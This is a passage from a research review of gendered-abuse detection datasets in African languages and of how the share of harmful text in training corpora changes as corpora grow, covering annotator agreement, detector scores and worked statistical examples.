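| Doxxing | Publishing private details; threatening to do so or urging others to |

The guidelines' examples of covert hostility include a remark that women should be cherished like flowers. ALTO therefore counts as abuse some polite stereotypes that most toxicity datasets would label harmless.

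In the first two batches, annotators disagreed about posts that attacked a man with a slur for women. After discussing them, they agreed to label such posts as gendered but not as gender-based violence, because the target was not a woman. They made an exception for slurs so extreme that they would probably distress women who read them, and relabelled earlier posts to match.

Labelling abuse by its target is reasonable for a moderator who wants to protect the person under attack, but it suits a text corpus less well. *No Safe Scroll* (2025), a Centre for Information Resilience study of comments on Ethiopian TikTok and YouTube accounts, found that people often insult men by comparing them to women, as in "You should have been a woman." Workshop participants also reported a rise in insults about menstruation. Software trained on such comments learns to treat womanhood as an insult, whoever the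 target was. Annotators should probably give these sentences their own label.

The Centre used the definition in Ethiopian law, which covers speech that promotes hatred, discrimination or attacks because of ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. This made the results more relevant to policy in Ethiopia, but annotators left out a good deal of hostile text, including political hatred and insults with no clear link to a protected characteristic. A comment that called a woman a lazy fool would count only if it connected the insult to her being a woman.

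Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked native speakers to define sexism for *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*. In the main survey, 43% of the answers described it as discrimination, 26% as inequality or bias and 20% as stereotyping. Speakers also contributed examples, such as the claim that women's advice is not worth taking. Asking speakers is a good way to find sexism that an English definition would overlook. However, 87.1% of the participants were men, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness, and the dataset also relies on translated English examples.

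### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a score that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa is the best known:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On whether a text was gendered, alpha was 0.40 in Arabic, 0.55 in Swahili and 0.66 in French. On the broad category of harm, it was between 0.47 and 0.54. These scores are moderate, but active learning was used to select difficult texts, and annotators would probably agree more on ordinary posts.

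Agreement scores from different studies are hard to compare because they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 comments as abusive, and five of those comments are the same. They agree on 90 comments. Because they both rarely use the label "abusive", chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. AfriHate used a version of kappa that assumes people would guess every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then 50%, and the same annotations score (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. AfriHate's scores of 0.46 to 0.81 are therefore no evidence that its annotators agreed more than ALTO's.

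Teams also settle disagreements between annotators differently. ALTO had two annotators per language and an expert who decided disputed cases. AfriHate took a majority vote among three or four labels but also published the individual labels, so others can see where a minority disagreed. For the Tigrinya benchmark, two people labelled each of the 900 test comments. They agreed on every label for 546, and two experts decided the rest. The other 12,817 comments each had only one annotator.

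Ibrahim and colleagues had the weakest check on their labels. One person labelled all the Afan Oromo posts and another all the Tigrinya ones. The researchers considered a second opinion unnecessary because these two had already labelled some Amharic posts alongside the main Amharic annotator. But kappa between pairs of the three was only 0.32 to 0.46 on those Amharic posts, which gives little reason to trust one person's labels in another language.

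### Women's judgement or a mixed panel

ALTO's annotators were all women, and most belonged to the partner organisations or consulted for them. Zhang and colleagues argue that people targeted by abuse often judge it differently from the majority, and that a majority vote can hide their view. If two men and one woman label a veiled sexual threat and only the woman recognises it, the threat is labelled harmless by majority vote.

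Gaim and colleagues instead hired four women and five men. A mixed panel may read comments more as speakers in general would, and it is easier to recruit where few people are available. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an all-women team leaves out other targets, such as gay men.

Women annotators can also miss abuse. Participants in the Centre for Information Resilience's workshops said that hostility to women was so normal in Ethiopia that many people no longer noticed it, and that women sometimes repeat it. Women also disagree with each other. The lowest agreement score in ALTO, 0.40, comes from women who were all between 25 and 30 and had degrees. Older women or women without a university education might have labelled the same text differently.

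Part of this dispute is about what a label should record. Women are better placed to judge whether a text would hurt or frighten the women it is about, but a mixed panel makes more sense if the label should record how most readers would classify the text. For a corpus that may demean women, the effect on women seems more important to record, and publishing every annotator's label would still let others study how readers in general classify the texts.

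None of these teams had women and men label the same texts separately to test how much the choice matters. The Tigrinya test comments could give a first answer, since a group of women and men labelled them in pairs. Someone who knew each annotator's gender could check whether women and men disagree more about comments on gender than about other comments. Only 78 of the 900 comments are about gender, so the answer would be rough.

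Annotators have to read a lot of abuse, some of it about people like themselves. ALTO's annotators had training in recognising and limiting trauma before they began. Ibrahim and colleagues offered their annotators individual support and access to professional help, and AfriHate's annotators could stop at any time. To protect the people in the texts, the ALTO team replaced usernames and links with placeholders and left posts that reveal private details out of the public dataset.

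### What ALTO's labels did for detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing detectors on the 2,117 items with a settled label: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Google's Perspective API (which does not support Swahili) and an English detector applied to machine translations. They then fine-tuned (further trained) language models on ALTO and older datasets, with one set of models trained on a single language each and another model trained on all three. They tested each of these models only on ALTO items that were not in its training data.

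The table shows F1 scores for abuse. The last two rows give the scores that two very simple rules would get on the same items, assuming all the abuse in ALTO counts as gendered.

| | Arabic | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing detector | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned, one language | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned, all three languages | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Flag everything | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
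| Flag everything about women or gender | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning helped the models find more abuse. In Swahili, the existing detector with the highest recall found 47% of the abuse, and the model trained on all three languages found 82%. The gain was especially large for covert hostility. The larger Safeguard model missed 50% of it in Arabic, 46% in French and 62% in Swahili. The model trained on all three languages missed 22% in Arabic, 18% in French and none in Swahili, though Swahili had only 21 such items.

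But the fine-tuned models also flagged far more harmless text about women. In Swahili, the larger Safeguard model flagged 19% of harmless gendered items, while the model fine-tuned on all three languages flagged 75%. One false alarm in French was a post in which a woman used the slang term for "easy girl" to mock a man who had wrongly taken her for one.

The last row of the table shows that a perfect detector of text about women or gender, with no understanding of abuse, would match the best model in French and easily beat it in Swahili. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognise the subject. Doing so works well on ALTO's Swahili test items, because they include 241 abusive texts and only 89 harmless ones about women or gender. Adding a few hundred ordinary posts about mothers, ministers and nurses would be an easy way to test this explanation and perhaps fix the problem.

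Zhang and colleagues also conclude that translation does not convey harm in Swahili, because the English detector missed 80% of objectifying texts and 77% of those that exposed private details. But the detector did better on other kinds of abuse. Given translations, it missed 44% of open insults and 33% of covert hostility, while the larger Safeguard model, given the original Swahili, missed 56% and 62%. Annotators who read 20 translations per language found that recent slang and covert abuse often got lost. Translation seems to work poorly for some kinds of abuse and tolerably for others.

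### How the other datasets compare

The next table compares what ALTO and the other datasets offer. It does not rank them, because their definitions and agreement measures differ.

| Dataset | What it labels | Size | Share aimed at women | Agreement | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTO | Online harm because of gender | 3,022 | About 42% of test items, mostly women | 0.47–0.54 | 0.68–0.82 |
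| Hausa | Sexist or not | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the labels | 0.86 |
| AfriHate | Hateful, abusive or neutral | 90,437 | 2.3% of hateful tweets, including some aimed at men | 0.46–0.81 | 0.78 on average |
| Tigrinya | Language that attacks, insults, demeans or threatens | 13,717 | No such label; 4.8% are about gender | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Ethiopian posts (2024) | Hate as Ethiopian law defines it | 7,005 | 21% of targets | 0.32–0.46 | No detector tested |

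The large datasets contain little text labelled as being about women. AfriHate has 384 hateful tweets with gender as a target across all 15 languages. Its annotators recorded targets only for hate, so the 36,802 tweets labelled "abusive" may include many insults to individual women that the labels don't identify. The Tigrinya benchmark has a topic called "sexist", with 663 comments, but this includes harmless talk about gender roles. The best F1 for this topic was 0.46, so the 0.87 for abuse in general is a poor guide to how well models detect abuse of women.

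GPT-4o did no better than chance in Tigrinya in the test on Ethiopian video comments described in the previous section, but it labelled about 72% of comments correctly on the Tigrinya benchmark by Gaim and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also an older model now, reached 79% after seeing a few examples. The benchmark concentrates on open abuse, which is probably easier to recognise than hatred of a protected group.

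GPT-5's F1 score for Hausa was 0.86 with five examples in its prompt but 0.73 with ten. More examples normally help or make little difference, so a fall this large suggests that the result is unstable. The model also mistook a question about women's place in the home for a sexist claim.

The Centre for Information Resilience's newer collection is larger, with 17,082 comments in Amharic, Afan Oromo, Tigrinya and English. The sample cannot be used to measure how common abuse of women is, so the Centre reports percentages within the hate aimed at each group. Insults made up 44.9% of the hate aimed at women and girls, claims that they are inferior 25.8%, and threats 9.6%. In a separate count of tone, 32.6% of the hate aimed at women and girls was stereotypical, compared with 16.9% for men and boys. Before labelling, a model removed apparently harmless comments in English and Amharic but not in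 the other two languages, so comparing the amount of hate between languages would be unwise.

### From comments to corpora

All these datasets come mainly from social media, while the mined corpora contain mostly religious, political and general web text, though they may include some social media. A detector trained on social media comments may therefore perform poorly on the mined corpora, even in the same language.

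There are already signs of this between social-media datasets. When Zhang and colleagues moved the existing detectors from ALTO to older datasets, average F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.20. Most of this fall came from lower precision, because abuse was much rarer in the older data. But average recall also fell, from 0.68 to 0.49, and rarity alone does not lower recall. The detectors missed abuse that looked different or that other annotators had defined differently.

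Religious text is likely to be especially hard to classify. The Centre found many comments that compared women to Satan or blamed them for Eve's sin. A model trained on these comments could learn to treat mentions of Eve as a sign of abuse and flag passages from Genesis. News that quotes abuse poses a similar problem. The fine-tuned models already flag most harmless Swahili text about women.

Published Tigrinya normally uses the Ge'ez script, but about 64% of the Tigrinya comments that Gaim and colleagues collected contained words in Latin letters, which people spell however they like. Comments also have context that corpus sentences lack. When GPT-4o received the title and a description of the video along with each comment, its accuracy without examples rose from 71.5% to 74.7%.

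Some kinds of harmful corpus text hardly appear in these datasets. ALTO has only 17 items with an agreed label of sexual harassment and no category for pornographic advertising, which may be common in mined text. The Centre points out that platforms may also have deleted the worst comments before researchers collected them. Abandoned spam sites, by contrast, have no moderators to remove harmful text.

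The definitions and the annotators' experience should transfer much better than the labels. A team could take ALTO's categories, add separate ones for sexual advertising and quoted abuse, and ask native speakers to label a few thousand sentences from NLLB, some chosen at random.

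## How the amount of harmful text varies with corpus size

The claim that larger corpora contain more harmful text can refer to the count of harmful sentences or to their rate, which is the share of all sentences that are harmful:

count = rate × number of sentences

If a corpus grows tenfold and the proportion of harmful text stays the same, the amount of harmful text also grows tenfold. The amount falls only if the proportion drops by more than 90%. A larger corpus will therefore almost always contain more harmful text, but whether the proportion also changes is a harder question.

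Some researchers compare languages whose corpora differ in size, such as Amharic and Tigrinya. Languages also differ in many other ways, including what people write online and how well software handles it. Other researchers compare a smaller and a larger version of one collection, which is closer to what happens when developers add text. These comparisons are easy to confuse. Nigatu and colleagues compared languages, but the earlier study they cite as agreeing with them compared two collections of English image captions.

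### Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya

Nigatu and colleagues report that "the language with the most data had more toxic and harmful topics". That language is Amharic, with 16.14 million sentence pairs in NLLB, compared with 3.23 million for Afan Oromo and 1.39 million for Tigrinya. They base this finding on the word lists from their topic models. They did not measure the rate of harmful sentences in any of the languages or report how many topics in each they considered harmful.

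Some of this evidence is unrelated to corpus size. The topic that included "hot girls" and "monster" came from MAFAND, a benchmark that covers Amharic but not Afan Oromo or Tigrinya, so those two languages could not have produced a similar topic from it. MAFAND is also the smallest corpus in the audit, with 1,940 sentences, so a harmful topic there does little to suggest that harm grows with size.

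Without MAFAND, the claim depends mainly on the NLLB topic that contained a slur for female sex workers. With only three languages, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Even if each language were equally likely to have the worst topics, the one with the largest corpus would have them one time in three.

One advantage of the method is that it compares something closer to rates than counts, although the word lists don't give actual rates. Each NLLB topic model had 50 topics whatever the size of the corpus, so a topic of average size covers 2% of the text in every language. A subject therefore needs roughly the same share of the text to get its own topic in Amharic as in Tigrinya.

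Harmful subjects in Afan Oromo text are less likely to appear among the corpus's topics, because the corpus contains so much text in other languages. One published topic consists largely of English words, including "tattoo", "download" and "video", and topics like this leave fewer for Afan Oromo text.

The mixed-up text also changes the sizes being compared. Of the roughly 300 Afan Oromo sentences that the team read, only 53.8% were entirely in the language. If the sample is typical, the corpus has about 1.7 million usable pairs:

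3.23 million × 0.538 = 1.74 million

Allowing for sampling error, the figure is between about 1.6 and 1.9 million. That is not far from Tigrinya's 1.39 million, though the team did not sample the Tigrinya text in the same way. In effect, the audit compares one large corpus with two small ones of similar size.

The other results do not rise or fall steadily with corpus size either. The highest share of female names was in the Afan Oromo part of NLLB, the middle-sized of the three. The gap between masculine and feminine verbs was wider in Amharic, the largest, and Tigrinya, the smallest, than in Afan Oromo, probably because of their grammar. The team links mixed-language topics to having less data, but these were more common in Afan Oromo than in Tigrinya, which has less data.

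The claim about Amharic is a reasonable warning that a large corpus can contain serious abuse, but it is weak evidence that the rate of abuse rises with corpus size.

### Usable text and pornography in many languages

Kreutzer and colleagues made a broader comparison in their audit of 205 corpora. Their figures for pornography are the closest available measure of sexualised text about women, but they leave out most insults and stereotypes.

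The share of usable text, meaning lines that the volunteers marked as correct, increases with the size of a language's corpus. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the languages by size with their order by share of usable text and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.66 in mC4, 0.53 in CCAligned, 0.49 in WikiMatrix, 0.43 in ParaCrawl and 0.37 in OSCAR.

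There are large exceptions, though. Javanese has 1.5 million pairs in CCAligned, but only 5% of the sampled pairs were correct. As with Afan Oromo in NLLB, a developer can tell little from the published size about how much Javanese text they would get.

Pornography does not follow this pattern. The next table groups the 65 audited CCAligned languages by corpus size and averages the published results within each group.

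| Sentence pairs in the corpus | Languages | Usable pairs | Pornographic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 15 | 21% | 0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 4% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 18 | 44% | 2.9% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 10 | 39% | 6.7% |
| Over 10 million | 11 | 55% | 2.3% |

Pornography does not consistently increase or decrease with corpus size. Of the corpora in the first two rows, the larger contains much more of it, but of those in the second and last rows, the larger contains less.

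Among the languages of Ethiopia, CCAligned reverses the pattern that Nigatu and colleagues describe. It has about 347,000 Amharic pairs, and none of the roughly 200 that volunteers read was pornographic. It has only about 22,000 Oromo pairs, but 24 in a sample of 100 were pornographic. This difference is too large to be chance, but it is almost no evidence of what Oromo speakers write. Only 2 of the 100 pairs were correct, so at least 22 of the 24 pornographic ones were mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Most likely, spam was mislabelled as Oromo.

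The trend is clearer in OSCAR. Volunteers found 17 pornographic lines across the 51 languages they audited, and 16 came from the six largest corpora, which have over 100 million sentences each. On average, 2.7% of the audited lines from these six were pornographic. In the 14 corpora with about 8,000 to 13 million sentences, volunteers found one pornographic line among roughly 1,500 audited. Most of the other corpora had fewer than 100 sentences, too few to be informative. OSCAR's developers did not filter for content, so this is probably the audit's best evidence that corpora in larger languages can have a higher rate of pornography.

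### Two averages and the weight of English

Kreutzer and colleagues also summarised each collection with two averages. A macro-average gives every language the same weight, and a micro-average weights each language by its size. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 sentences in one language are pornographic, and 1% of the 99,000 sentences in another. The macro-average is 5.5%, which describes the typical language. The micro-average is about 1.1%, which is the chance that a sentence picked at random from the whole collection is pornographic.

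Smaller languages tend to have higher rates if the macro-average is higher than the micro-average, and larger languages do if it is lower. The table shows both averages for pornography.

| Collection | Macro-average | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| ParaCrawl | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| mC4 | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| OSCAR | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| WikiMatrix | 0% | 0% |

Pornography therefore seems more common in smaller languages in three collections and in larger languages in OSCAR. But the macro-averages appear to be shares of all the lines that volunteers read, so languages with bigger samples count for more. In CCAligned, volunteers seem to have read several hundred lines of Wolof instead of the usual 100, and 18.5% of them were pornographic. Weighting all 65 languages equally lowers the CCAligned figure from 5.3% to 3.7%, which removes most of the gap.

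The weakness of the micro-averages is that they depend heavily on English, which makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR and about 71% of those in the languages that volunteers audited. The English rate comes from a sample of 100 lines, one of which was pornographic. If the sample had contained none, OSCAR's micro-average would have been 0.9%, and with two it would have been 2.3%.

A single line could have reversed the result in mC4. English makes up about 55% of the audited part, and none of its roughly 100 sampled lines was pornographic. One pornographic line would have raised the micro-average from 0.08% to about 0.63%, well above the macro-average of 0.36%. The mC4 figures therefore don't show whether smaller or larger languages have more pornography.

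A sample of 100 lines is enough to show that half of a corpus is in the wrong language, but harmful text is so rare that the sample is much too small to rank languages by how much of it they contain.

### Larger samples from mC4

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) searched far more text for *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. To test what language models write in response to toxic passages in 17 languages, they collected over 100 million documents, mainly from mC4 and The Pile, a mostly English collection, and scored them with Google's Perspective API. They count a text as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that others would probably leave the conversation.

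In Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish, less than 0.01% of a sample of 5 million mC4 documents was toxic. Toxic text was so scarce that the team translated passages from other languages to fill the gaps, which produced about 70,000 of the dataset's 425,000 prompts. The rates in the other eight languages were higher, but the team does not give exact figures.

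Corpus size does not separate the languages with higher rates of toxic text from those with almost none. According to the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, mC4 has about 3.1 billion sentences in English, 333 million in French and 18.5 million in Hindi. English and Hindi had higher rates of toxic text, while French had almost none.

The filter on mC4 may be responsible for much of this split, since its list of bad words could be good in one language and poor in another. Perspective API may also be stricter in some languages. Jain and colleagues cite research that found it wrongly scores German text as more toxic. The low rates are therefore based on one classifier's scores for text that had already been filtered. All 17 languages also have far more text than Tigrinya or Afan Oromo.

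The same study is better known for finding that models generate more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. That finding does not mean that smaller corpora are more toxic.

### What newer web corpora add

More recent collections are much larger, and their developers have published some checks for individual languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of web text in almost 200 languages. Native or fluent speakers read random documents in 23 of them, 348 per language on average, and marked any that contained pornography.

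The rate was below 2% for most languages. The table gives the ranges compatible with the samples for six languages whose corpus sizes the team also published.

| Language | Documents in the corpus | Pornographic documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18 billion | 0–2% |
| Spanish | 725 million | 0–1% |
| French | 603 million | 0–4% |
| Czech | 107 million | 0–1% |
| Finnish | 49 million | 2–4% |
| Galician | 4 million | 0–1% |

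Finnish had a higher rate than Spanish, although its corpus is about a fifteenth of the size. Galician, whose corpus is far smaller than either, had a low rate. Norwegian Bokmål had the highest range of the 23 languages, 2–7%, and Norwegian has about 37 million documents. Yoruba, the only African language in the check, had a range of 0–3%. Again, these figures are no reason to expect the rate to rise or fall steadily with corpus size.

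Small corpora also differ from large ones in subject matter. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on another large web collection, inspected over 500 of the collection's languages and found that many low-resource corpora contained almost nothing except text from the Bible or Wikipedia. In HPLT 3.0, biblical websites supplied more than half of the documents for up to 25 languages. A corpus like this will have little or no pornography because of its sources, not its small size. Tripling it by adding forums and shopping sites would probably raise the rate, while tripling it with more scripture probably would not.

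Developers' filtering choices can matter just as much. For the training data of *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual language model, developers removed toxic text from the 20 languages with the most data and used the FineWeb2 text for the other languages unchanged. The languages with less data could therefore have a higher rate of toxic text even if all languages started at the same rate.

Raw counts can be misleading when corpora differ greatly in size. In the searches of FineWeb2 by Altemir Marinas and colleagues, listed terms averaged 5,290 exact matches in the German text and 15 in the Swiss German text, but the German corpus is about 5,600 times as large. Per gigabyte, Swiss German had over 15 times as many matches. This comparison is also doubtful, because the searches appear to have been limited to 10,000 matches per term, which would lower the German figures.

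### A smaller and a larger version of one collection

Nigatu and colleagues support their claim by citing *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). The study compares LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, with its successor LAION-2B-en, which has over 2 billion. Developers use both to train software that generates or searches for images. The captions are English alt text, which website owners add to describe an image to people who cannot see it.

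The team drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. A classifier gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The team's main measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions for which at least one score exceeds a chosen threshold:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions with any score above 0.5 ÷ captions scored

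The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The samples were large enough that the 95% confidence intervals, 0.292–0.304% and 0.341–0.347%, do not overlap. The larger collection also had a higher rate for each of the three kinds of speech and at every threshold the team tried.

Birhane and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 12%, although 0.344 is 15% more than 0.298. They deliberately compared the lowest plausible rate for the larger collection with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one:

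(0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 = 12%

(Their exact figure is 12.26%, probably because they calculated it before rounding.) The 12% is therefore a cautious minimum, and 15% is the best single estimate.

The number of flagged captions rose much more than the rate did. By the team's estimates, it grew nearly sevenfold, from about 1.2 million in LAION-400M to about 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of this increase comes from the larger collection's size. If the rate had stayed at 0.298%, LAION-2B-en would still have had about 7 million flagged captions, so the higher rate accounts for about 1 million.

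Those 8 million captions include repeats. Nearly 30% of the image-caption pairs in LAION-2B-en, or 700 million, are duplicates, so one hateful caption may be counted many times. Classifier errors also affect the estimates. If false alarms were equally common in both collections, the relative rise in truly hateful captions would be greater than 15%, because part of the 0.298% would be a constant rate of false alarms. If the added captions were of a kind the classifier often wrongly flags, the rise would be smaller. The team published no human check of the flagged captions, so neither possibility is easy to rule out.

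The larger collection was also filtered less strictly. LAION's developers used a model called CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept only pairs that scored above a minimum. They lowered this minimum from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues mention two possible causes of the higher rate: the lower minimum and heavier use of poor-quality parts of the web. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of enlarging the collection from the effect of relaxing the filter.

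That limitation makes the result more relevant to low-resourced languages in one way, because their developers often get more text by accepting lower standards. Meta's team did this for NLLB when it accepted lower language-identification scores for smaller languages. But LAION is otherwise a distant comparison, because its English captions are short and commercial, and identifying their language did not depend on poor tools. The researchers who studied LAION used a classifier trained to detect both misogyny and racism, and they give no separate rate for abuse of women. They found captions describing sexual violence against women beside inoffensive images, but did not establish how common these were.

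### Testing the effect in a low-resourced language

Two versions of HPLT can also be compared, in many languages. HPLT 3.0 has about 11 billion documents in languages other than English, compared with 6.1 billion in HPLT 2.0. Oepen and colleagues listed the most common words and phrases in each language and found that phrases from adult sites were more prominent in the newer version, notably in European languages.

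This is only weak evidence that the rate rose, because the team had also removed duplicates more thoroughly, which greatly reduced the number of repeated phrases from Wikipedia. Phrases from adult sites could have moved up the list just because the Wikipedia phrases had disappeared from it. Readers who checked documents by hand found similarly low rates in both versions for most languages, but their samples were too small to reveal a modest change.

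Adding text can also improve a collection. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* found that documents from newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely to be unnatural, for example because they were spam or machine-translated, as those from older crawls. The paper suggests this is because Common Crawl changed how it selects websites in 2017. It did not measure abuse of women.

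Nobody seems to have compared how much abuse of women appears in smaller and larger versions of a corpus in Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya. The public version of NLLB makes this fairly easy, because it includes the margin score of each pair. A researcher could build a smaller Amharic corpus by raising the minimum score from 1.06 to, say, 1.10, and then compare the rate of demeaning sentences in the pairs above and below the new minimum. This would be similar to the change in LAION, but without a new crawl or a different source of text.

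The smaller the effect, the more sentences speakers have to label to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as the one in LAION, from 0.298% to 0.344%, they would have to label about 240,000 sentences from each group, which is impractical without a good detector. Detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would take only about 7,800 sentences from each group, or less than three working days of reading per group at ten seconds a sentence.

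Software could help repeat such checks as corpora grow. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), researchers had an AI agent write tests for the Slovak part of FineWeb2. The tests, not the agent, label the text, so anyone can rerun them on a later version. Speakers of the language would first need to check any tests for abuse of women against their own labels. A developer could then measure the rate of abuse before and after each addition of text, using the same definition both times.

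## Why adding data does not remove the depictions

Adding text to a corpus deletes nothing from it. It can only dilute the harmful sentences that are already there, and only if the new text is cleaner than the old. Suppose a corpus has N sentences, of which a share r is harmful, and a developer adds M sentences, of which a share q is harmful. The rate in the larger corpus is:

new rate = (Nr + Mq) ÷ (N + M)

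This always lies between r and q, so the rate falls only if q is below r. The count, Nr + Mq, never falls.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a corpus grows from 3 million sentences, roughly the size of the Afan Oromo part of NLLB, to 16 million, roughly the size of the Amharic part. The rates in the table are invented.

| | Harmful sentences | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million sentences, 0.2% harmful | 6,000 | 0.20% |
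| After adding 13 million that are 0.5% harmful | 71,000 | 0.44% |
| After adding 13 million that are 0.05% harmful | 12,500 | 0.08% |

In the last row, the rate of harmful sentences in the new text is a quarter of the old rate. That would be a very good result for a web crawl, but the corpus still ends up containing twice as many harmful sentences as before.

Dilution also cannot bring the rate below q, the rate in the new text. If the new text is 0.05% harmful, halving the original rate requires adding 6 million sentences, twice the size of the original corpus. No amount of new text that is 0.1% harmful would halve it.

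The same formula applies to women's share of names, which was below 19% in every corpus that Nigatu and colleagues audited. If women's share of all name mentions is also below 19% in each corpus, it would be below 19% in any combination of them. Raising it higher would require text from other sources.

### Random error and systematic skew

Many developers nevertheless expect size to make up for poor quality. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "scale beats noise" narrative. According to this view, developers can skip expensive checking because the correct examples in a huge collection will outweigh the faulty ones.

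This argument works for random errors. If a tenth of the Amharic sentences containing the word for "nurse" are mistranslated, each in a different way, the correct translation will stand out more clearly as the corpus grows. But if most of the sentences about nurses are about women, that pattern will also stand out more clearly.

The margin of error for a percentage shows the difference. For a random sample of n names, of which a share p is female, it is roughly:

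margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If 15% of the names in a source are female, a sample of 1,000 names gives 15% plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. With 100,000 names the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, and with 10 million to 0.02. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 15%, but the estimate doesn't get closer to women's share of the population.

Statisticians have a formula for this problem in surveys, where some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. It comes from Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, and *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies it to machine learning:

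error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. The correlation ρ measures how far the decision to respond goes together with the answer. In a random sample it is close to zero. Comparing this error with that of a random sample gives the number of randomly chosen people who would be equally informative:

effective sample size = f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²

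Meng estimated this correlation from a survey about the 2016 US election and found it to be only about 0.005 for people's answers on whether they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would give only about as much information as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters (0.0101 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 400). If the correlation stayed the same, another 2.3 million answers would add the equivalent of only about 400 more random voters.

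Later surveys show the same pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a 2024 US election poll's estimates of Trump's vote were within the expected margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by over ten times the standard error in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccination in India. The one with about 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a more carefully designed one with about 2,700.

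The comparison with corpora is imperfect because an election has a true result, while nobody has agreed what share of women a corpus should have. Whether a larger crawl helps therefore depends on its aim. It may well reproduce more accurately what people have put on the Amharic web, but it will not describe women as they are wherever the web differs from the world.

### Why the added text is seldom cleaner

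Developers rarely have an unused source of text to add. NLLB already contains much of the older Amharic-English religious text. The table shows the overlap that Nigatu and colleagues found for each collection, with the number of pairs that would be new in the last column.

| Collection | Pairs | Already in NLLB | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large mixed corpus, training part | 5,796,660 | 8.8% | 5,284,204 |
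| Bible, news and magazines, training part | 140,000 | 39.4% | 84,776 |
| Bible published by Jehovah's Witnesses | 31,062 | 11.9% | 27,368 |
| News | 13,562 | 0.9% | 13,442 |
| Ethiopic Bible | 11,726 | 70.9% | 3,407 |
| Electronic Bible | 6,528 | 73.7% | 1,720 |
| Legal text | 5,371 | 2.8% | 5,223 |
| Daily religious quotations | 4,706 | 55.3% | 2,102 |
| African almanac | 1,431 | 0.6% | 1,423 |
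| Award speeches | 153 | 0% | 153 |

Apart from the first, these collections would add at most 140,000 new pairs to the 16.14 million in NLLB, an increase of less than 1%. Even if none of the new pairs were harmful, a 0.3% share of harmful pairs would fall only to about 0.297%.

The first collection is a counterexample, since over 90% of it is new. If all the new pairs were harmless, they would lower the rate by about a quarter. However, Nigatu and colleagues elsewhere list what seems to be the same collection with only 33,955 pairs, so it is unclear what the 5.8 million pairs contain. Almost all of the news and legal text is also new, but there is little of it.

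New text may also be worse because developers tend to use the best sources first. Scripture, Wikipedia and professional news are easy to find and mostly fluent. Once these are in the corpus, more text has to come from forums, online shops and machine-translated sites. Developers can also get more text by relaxing their filters, as Meta's team did for smaller languages and LAION's developers did for image captions.

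The overall rate of harmful text in an enlarged corpus can understate the rate in the added text. In the first worked case, the overall rate rises to 0.44%, but the added text is 0.5% harmful. A developer deciding whether to add another batch should therefore sample that batch separately.

Nigatu and colleagues note that developers also increasingly use machine translation to produce new text for low-resourced languages. Such text may contain fewer insults than a web crawl, but it is skewed toward masculine forms. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested language models on sentences that mentioned a profession without indicating the person's gender. Llama2 and TowerBase chose a masculine translation about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow instructions, chose feminine forms about 25% of the time. Adding its translations to a corpus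 in which 15% of such forms are feminine would raise that share a little, but never above 25%.

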